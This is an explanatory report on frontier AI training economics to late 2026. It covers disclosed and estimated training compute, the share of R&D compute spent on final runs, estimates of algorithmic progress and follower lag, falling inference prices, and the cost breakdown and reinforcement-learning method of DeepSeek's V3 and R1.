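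Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and tripling it would then nearly triple the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models but hasn't published how much compute they took.

### What Anthropic disclosed about 2026

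A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, puts the record cost of a training run as of July 2026 at roughly ten times that of GPT-4, after inflation. The trend of Cottier and colleagues implied about eighteen times. The shortfall may partly reflect missing information, because the record in a database rises only when someone manages to estimate the cost of a bigger run. Outsiders lack even a crude estimate of training compute for almost every leading model of the past year, as Ritchie (2026) complained in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. This also makes very large runs hard to count. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, and an extrapolation from Epoch AI's data gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but nobody can now check that number.

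On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Many had used "considerably less", according to the passage backslashN quotes. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same on social media and added that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

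A run just under 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $160 million, between a seventh and a third of what the trend implied for 2026, depending on the month. Anthropic may have paid more, because rental prices rose that year, or less, because it also rents chips that Amazon and Google design.

Kaplan attributes this mainly to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. That is a prediction, but the claim about existing models comes from people who know the actual figures. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing those figures would help competitors, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure also supported Anthropic's case for lower compute thresholds in AI laws, although McCandlish expected these to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

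The statement gives no total for any single model, and "most" allows for large exceptions. Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. His figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5 would make it about as expensive as Grok 4. His earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models is a reason for caution. He had inferred their size from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, then used that size to estimate the compute needed to train them. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the hardware involved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

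The figure also may not cover everything that went into a model. A developer can train one very large model and use it to write training data for smaller ones. Epoch AI had already asked whether the smaller model's total should then include the larger model's training. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved one of its Opus models using Mythos. If so, the low figure for that model depended on a much larger run that Anthropic had already paid for.

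The disclosure also covers only released models, and Anthropic had three internal ones between August and November 2026. The two later models scored higher on the company's index than Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and the November model was 6.9 points ahead of it. Nesov guesses that the next large model, whose pretraining Anthropic postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would cost $2.4 billion at the rate in the worked example, though newer chips should make it cheaper. If he is right, Anthropic's first billion-dollar run will come in 2027, close to the date Cottier and colleagues gave.

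Other developers may already have paid that much. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their data. In May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre in Memphis. By August the site held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and had cost $35.8 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Using a quarter of that capacity for three months, at $2 per H100 per hour, would cost $1.2 billion. xAI had the means for a billion-dollar run, but it shares the site with paying customers, and how much of the capacity went to Grok 5 is unknown.

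The first of the four claims was that frontier training runs would come to cost a billion dollars or more. As of December 2026, no run has been proven to cost that much, though a few of the largest may have. But Anthropic's figures show that a developer could advance the frontier in 2026 for much less.

### How much goes to final runs?

Total spending on computing is much larger than spending on a single training run. According to the same filing, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at the two Colossus sites, with lower payments in the first two months. One month's rent at the full rate is more than Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost at the start of 2027.

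Anthropic uses its computing to serve customers and to develop models, and final training runs are only part of development. Denain and Wu estimated the share of development compute that went to final runs at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on compute for research and development. They had also released most of their models openly, so outsiders could estimate the cost of the final runs.

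Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, because developers pay for a model before releasing it. They then converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the cost equation. Since nobody knows the exact utilisation or price per chip-hour, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

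| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | All R&D compute as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | 22.6% | 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% | 8 |

Cottier and colleagues had put that multiple between 1.2 and 4 for a single model. Company-wide figures are higher because they include abandoned models and research not tied to a particular release. On these numbers, the final training runs for a year's worth of OpenAI models cost about $480 million in total.

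The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments make up a smaller share of the computing, because the chips used for them spend more time idle, between jobs or after a failure. Z.ai's total includes only what it paid outside suppliers, not the cost of its own hardware, so the share for final runs looks too large.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That is a lower bound because the calculation still includes research spending on video. With only three companies and such uncertain estimates, the differences between their shares mean little. It matters more that final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the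 others.

### How fast total spending grew

OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud services in 2025, including the computing that serves customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If about half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute would cost around $25 billion in 2026.

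Anthropic started much smaller and has grown faster. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase of about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, based on press reports of the company's own projections.

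Anthropic has also agreed to pay for compute in later years. Its payments to SpaceX alone would total about $44 billion by May 2029, more than its entire compute bill for a year at the third-quarter rate. That money may not all go toward developing models, since Anthropic also needs compute to serve its customers. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so the total could change.

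These totals come closer to what the executives predicted. OpenAI's $9 billion of R&D compute in 2025 is close to the "$10 billion model" that Amodei thought might exist by then. But his figure for the most expensive models in 2023, about $100 million, was roughly the cost of a single run. Comparing a single run in 2023 with all of a company's R&D compute in 2025 would make almost any forecast of rapid growth look correct.

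### Is the research programme the real barrier?

Someone who still expects costs to limit the frontier to a few firms can argue that the final run was never the real obstacle, because a newcomer who could afford one would still not know which data and methods to use. On this view, expensive research makes the final run cheap, and the cost of that research has risen much faster than Cottier and colleagues expected the cost of a run to rise.

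Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single runs need less of it than people thought. The leaders also have far more of it than before. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic could compete with a compute budget of less than half a billion dollars. A start-up with that budget in 2026 would have about one ninetieth of what Anthropic now spends in a year.

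The leading firms have so far managed to raise such sums. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from the company's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This fits Vipra and Korinek's fixed-cost argument, in which customers pay for the next model, a source of funding that a newcomer with no customers lacks.

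But the totals overstate how much a newcomer would need. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, an expense that a company without users wouldn't have. The chips a newcomer would need also exist. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, though it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share.

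Spending also predicts success poorly among the companies that can afford it. Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its models were often better at coding in those years. Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly as many as Anthropic, and was still trying to catch up in 2026. A company spends what its revenue and investors allow, so we cannot use the leaders' budgets to work out the smallest budget that would have been enough.

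MiniMax and Z.ai built their models with R&D compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million, and the Chinese company DeepSeek also reported low training costs. One possible explanation is that leaders spend most of their research money finding out what works, and followers who can learn the answer avoid much of that expense. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's, and MiniMax's was clearly larger only when its video models were included, so the data give this explanation little support. They do show that a company can run a complete research programme, including experiments and failed attempts, for less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent. Whether the research budget is a barrier therefore depends on how good a model the smaller sum can buy and how long after the leaders'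 models it arrives.

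## How fast did the same capability become cheaper to train?

A developer that cannot afford the largest training runs can wait, because better methods and chips make any model cheaper to match after its release. The best available estimate, which is very uncertain, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a final training run to match Grok 4 one year after its release would cost about $80 million instead of $490 million, even if chip prices stayed the same.

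### Separating better methods from more compute

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that cut the compute needed for a given capability. It is hard to measure because new models usually have both better methods and more compute than old ones, and either could explain why they are better.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. If the two are equal, the model should score about 50%. Because the sets of benchmarks overlap, the scale also allows comparisons between models that nobody tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different numbering.)

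They then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way, where ln is the natural logarithm:

capability = slope × ln(compute) + algorithmic quality

The slope is the gain from extra compute when the methods stay the same. The estimate comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation included four models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average slope was 0.168.

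With the slope fixed, any capability that compute does not explain counts as algorithmic quality. Among the models that were the best at their release, it rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer that waits a year should therefore need about a sixth of the compute for the same score. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the gain and more compute for the rest.

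The result depends heavily on which Llama generation sets the slope:

| Models used for the slope | Slope | Yearly fall in compute needed, judged by the most capable models | Yearly fall, judged by the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |
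| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 9-fold (3 to 40) |

A lower slope means compute helps less, so algorithms account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate based on the most capable models would be four- or fivefold. The last column follows the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, whether or not they were the most capable.

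A follower may care about a slightly different rate, how fast it becomes cheaper to match the current best model, however inefficiently that model was trained. A LessWrong post from December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested this rate could be 60-fold a year. One reader objected that the result was driven by Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader agreed that later developers could match such models far more cheaply. But a follower should not expect a 60-fold saving when the leader trains efficiently, as Anthropic says it does.

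### Did progress speed up?

An earlier estimate was about half as high. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year (range 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Scharre assumed almost the same rate when he forecast that capabilities would spread quickly behind the frontier.

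The rise from threefold to sixfold may not mean that progress sped up, because the ranges overlap and the two studies measured different things. The older study measured how well models predict text, while the newer one used benchmarks of skills such as mathematics and coding. The newer scores therefore include gains from reinforcement learning, which a pretrained model's prediction error cannot reflect, as Kaplan points out.

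The older estimate may also be too high. It implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period. In a 2025 note, Whitfill argued that models with more compute tended to look more efficient, and that correcting for this could cut the total gain about tenfold. Efficiency would then have grown a little more than twofold per year.

### Cheaper chips

Better chips reduce the cost in dollars further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing speed a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain from algorithms each year, this would make the same capability about 8.5 times cheaper to train each year, or about four times cheaper if the gain from algorithms is threefold.

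The lower figure fits two older examples that Pilz and colleagues give. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost fell about threefold a year.

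Chip rental prices don't always fall. The price of renting an H100 rose between late 2025 and October 2026, so a developer renting H100s got less computing for its money. Any reduction in the cost of training the same capability over that period had to come from better algorithms or newer hardware.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs let more developers reach a given level, but they also help the leaders. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. In their model, hardware turns money into compute, and algorithms turn compute into performance:

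performance = algorithms(hardware(money))

Better hardware or algorithms let developers get more performance for the same money. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on a training run and another spends $100 million. After a year of progress, the smaller developer may be able to build what only the larger one could build before (the access effect). But the larger developer can use the same improvements to build something even better (the performance effect). It stays ahead as long as it keeps outspending the smaller one and performance has no ceiling.

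Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives a useful advantage. But in trading or litigation, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small lead could be worth a lot.

How long does a follower have to wait? Suppose that a leader reaches some level of capability, and that a follower has 1/k as much compute. If the compute needed for that level falls g-fold a year, after t years it has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. The follower can reach the level when gᵗ equals k, so

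lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower is about 25 months behind if needs fall threefold a year and 15 months behind if they fall sixfold. Other values give these lags:

| Follower's compute | Needs fall 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 of the leader's | 19 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1/10 | 40 months | 25 months | 15 months |
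| 1/30 | 59 months | 37 months | 23 months |
| 1/100 | 80 months | 50 months | 31 months |

The lag grows much more slowly than the difference in compute. A leader that goes from ten to a hundred times the follower's compute only doubles its lead in time. If the ratio stays the same, so does the lag, even while both developers' budgets grow. The leaders would keep pulling away, as Anthropic predicted in its 2023 presentation, only if their compute kept growing faster than everyone else's or algorithmic progress slowed down.

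The formula also assumes that the follower's compute stays flat while it waits. A follower that doubles its compute every year catches up sooner, because its compute rises as the requirement falls. Starting from a tenth of the leader's compute, its lag would be 15 months instead of 25 at the threefold rate, and 11 instead of 15 at the sixfold rate. Cheaper chips also shorten the wait if the follower's budget is fixed in dollars, because the same money buys more compute.

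Secrecy lengthens the follower's lag. In the formula, the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, but Pilz and colleagues expected large developers to have better methods and hardware of their own. If each improvement reaches the follower six months late, the lag is six months longer. The follower also needs data and skilled engineers, which the formula leaves out. But it may need less compute than the formula implies if it uses distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the leader's stronger model.

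### Do smaller developers get the same savings?

Some algorithmic improvements help more when a developer uses more compute. If most algorithmic progress is of this kind, a single yearly rate overstates how much cheaper training became for developers with small budgets.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer methods. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the LSTM, a leading network design before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it and is still used in current language models. All the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor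 of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers had not tested, such as better training data, brought the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold implied by the 2024 estimate.

They found most of the missing progress by training both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute increased. On their fitted curves, halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical compute budget in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers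 cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

Dividing compute better between parameters and data also brought a gain that depends on scale. Developers had followed a rule from 2020 that made models too large for the amount of text used to train them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post explaining these findings, describes this as the one mistake in an otherwise well-tuned recipe, corrected only in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved training efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale.

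These two changes account for 88% of their 3,360-fold total for 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of chips doubling in value for money every two years.

They conclude that developers with more compute gained more from algorithmic progress. On their fitted curves, the switch to Transformers gave the leader a boost about 2.4 times as large as it gave a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. Small developers may also have trouble finding such improvements, because a method that works very well at large scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small experiment.

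The exact numbers are uncertain because they rely on extrapolating from small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Reaching the 2023 scale meant extending the curves to roughly 100,000 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Another version of the check gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two large changes still accounted for most of the progress in these checks. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

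"Small" also means something different here than in a discussion of frontier competition. A company with a tenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run can still train with 10²⁵ FLOP, which is hundreds of times the study's compute budget for 2023 and enough to benefit from methods that do little at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The findings matter to such a company mainly because they cast doubt on the value of g. A follower trying to match a model from 2026 already uses Transformers and cannot make that switch again. It can save compute only through methods that appear after the leader's run. A long-run average also includes gains from old discoveries that became more valuable as budgets rose. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of models that use only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, these models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary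 Transformers does not grow.

The error is smaller when a company compares its new methods with the previous year's, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson examines whether AI systems that do AI research could improve very quickly without more chips, but the same arithmetic applies to a follower whose compute stays flat. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used only 10²⁵ FLOP again, the new methods would have been worth 2.5 times as much compute, because the rest of the gain appears only at the larger scale.

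Davidson considers this effect small for his purposes. It matters more for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, whose lag would be 30 months at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress and wants them to publish the data. The sixfold estimate has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues assumed that progress was equally fast at every scale and lacked the data to check, so the estimate may be too high for a follower with a flat budget.

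### Cheaper to use is not the same as cheaper to train

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the estimated cost of training it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

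Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, for performance that had just become available. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. Part of the 13-fold fall may therefore come from lower profit margins. A reader of their article, Nils Lehr, added that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, which would also make prices fall faster than costs.

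Prices fell much more slowly by other measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted prices roughly halved each year. This is slower than the 13-fold figure probably in part because Zhu's index covers prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest option. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu removed those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking hardly changed, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate.

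Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models use many more tokens per task, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

None of these figures shows how much a new developer must pay to train a model. A company can charge less for using a model by accepting a lower profit or running the same model more efficiently, and neither makes training cheaper. It can even spend more on training in order to charge less, by training a small model on far more text than usual so that each answer takes less computing.

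Falling prices can make it harder for a newcomer to earn back its training costs. Suppose a follower reaches the leader's level 15 months late with a tenth of the compute. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it has to sell that performance for about one twenty-seventh of what the leader first charged. If running costs fall in line with prices, it needs nearly three times as many sales to recover its training costs as the leader did at launch prices, even though it spent only a tenth as much on training. By then the leader has a newer model and can charge more for it. A business that only wants to use AI gets the lower price without training anything.

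## Did reasoning models make it cheaper to compete?

Reasoning models made it cheaper to compete for a few months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of $5.6 million for the model it started from. A company that already had a strong model could add reasoning for less than a million dollars. By July, at least one leading developer was probably spending hundreds of times as much on the same kind of training.

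### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million hours of training on H800 chips and prices them at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, which DeepSeek completed in less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Preparing the model for longer texts took 119,000 hours, and all later training took 5,000.

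The figure got little attention until R1 came out a month later. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value, according to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Investors feared that powerful AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described V3 as a GPT-4-level model whose reported cost challenged assumptions about what frontier development requires.

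Some people doubted the number, but it is what the usual arithmetic predicts. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At $160 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the rate in the worked example, DeepSeek's pretraining would cost $5.3 million. DeepSeek's own figure is $5.328 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling laws instead and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours.

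The confusion came from comparing this figure with other companies' budgets. DeepSeek states that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The figure apparently also excludes the training of an early R1 model, which DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, all R&D compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. At the same ratio, the full cost of developing V3 would be $22 million to $56 million. Renting the cluster for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost $36 million.

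### Where the savings came from

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on H100s, eleven times as many as V3. Yet V3 performed as well or better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

Nearly all of that difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Many of V3's layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the eight that score highest for it. This lets V3 store a lot of knowledge in its 671 billion parameters while doing only a fraction of the arithmetic that using them all would require.

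Developers had known about this design for years, but it is hard to train. If the router favours a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use in the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the router directly, slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after each training step.

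Tokens also have to travel between chips to reach their experts. Moving the data over the H800's slow connections would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so the chips could send one batch of data while calculating with another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. With 8-bit numbers, one unusually large value can force a whole set onto a coarse scale and round the small ones to zero. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

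Even so, V3 and Llama got almost the same number of useful operations out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek's engineering probably made up for the slower connections and the extra difficulty of a sparse model, while the sparse design supplied the elevenfold saving. The Swiss model Apertus-70B, which uses all its parameters for every token, took about 6 million hours on newer H200 chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is more than twice as many hours as V3 took for a similar amount of text.

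Compressed attention saves more when a model is generating text than when it is being trained. For each new token, the model reads stored data about all the earlier ones, and in a long output this data fills the chip's memory. V3 stores the data in compressed form, which makes long outputs cheaper to generate. This matters for reasoning models because they may generate thousands of tokens before answering.

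### Amodei's reply

Within days of the market fall, Dario Amodei argued in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3 cost about what anyone should have expected.

DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models calls for more chip sanctions* quotes Amodei's arithmetic. The cost of a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal". Willison noted that Amodei also disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was between four and nine times cheaper.

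The factor of two is the weakest part of the calculation. It was a competitor's judgement, made in an essay that called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 39% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16%. But on real software problems, V3 solved 42% and Claude 51%. If the two models were equally good, V3 was ahead of the trend, but by a factor of three at most.

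Amodei also said that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American AI labs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The cluster that trained V3 would be only 4% of those chips. The estimate is an outsider's and may include chips that High-Flyer used for trading. Before V3's release, DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the obstacle was the American ban on advanced chips.

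Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's improvements that they did not already have. OpenAI soon showed that it could train a model as cheaply as DeepSeek had. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI scored it at 139.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with R1 at 139.3. OpenAI may have used its own stronger models to help train it, an advantage DeepSeek did not have.

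His broadest argument was that companies spend such savings on training better models, because a more capable model is so valuable. Total spending did keep rising at OpenAI and Anthropic. But companies do not have to spend the money on larger final training runs, and Anthropic did not for most of its 2026 models.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek developed its own method and published it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first experiment, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained version of V3 and used no human examples of reasoning.

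1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks each final answer. It compares solutions to mathematics problems with the correct result and runs code against tests. It also checks that the answer follows the required format.
3. Each answer gets a score relative to the other 15:

   advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

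4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older method, PPO, needs a second model to predict the expected reward, and that model is usually about as large as the first. Comparing the answers with one another removes the need for the second model.

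DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding only correct results and the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. As it increasingly went back over its own work, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

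R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It then trained V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from the model it had just trained, and finished with a shorter round of reinforcement learning.

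R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, and R1 took the same chips about 80 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this is how the bill divides:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, made these figures public. They leave out the cost of V3 and of preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's accounting.

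Amodei considered R1 less interesting than V3 because it largely reproduced what OpenAI had done with o1. A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong repost of his essay, objected that he was ignoring R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark thought significantly more important than R1. The reader had a point where newcomers are concerned, because R1-Zero showed that a developer could teach a model to reason without human-written reasoning and without seeing o1's, which OpenAI kept hidden. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it did not start entirely from scratch.

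### How close did R1 come to o1?

DeepSeek's comparison shows where the reasoning training helped most. The o1 scores come from OpenAI because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
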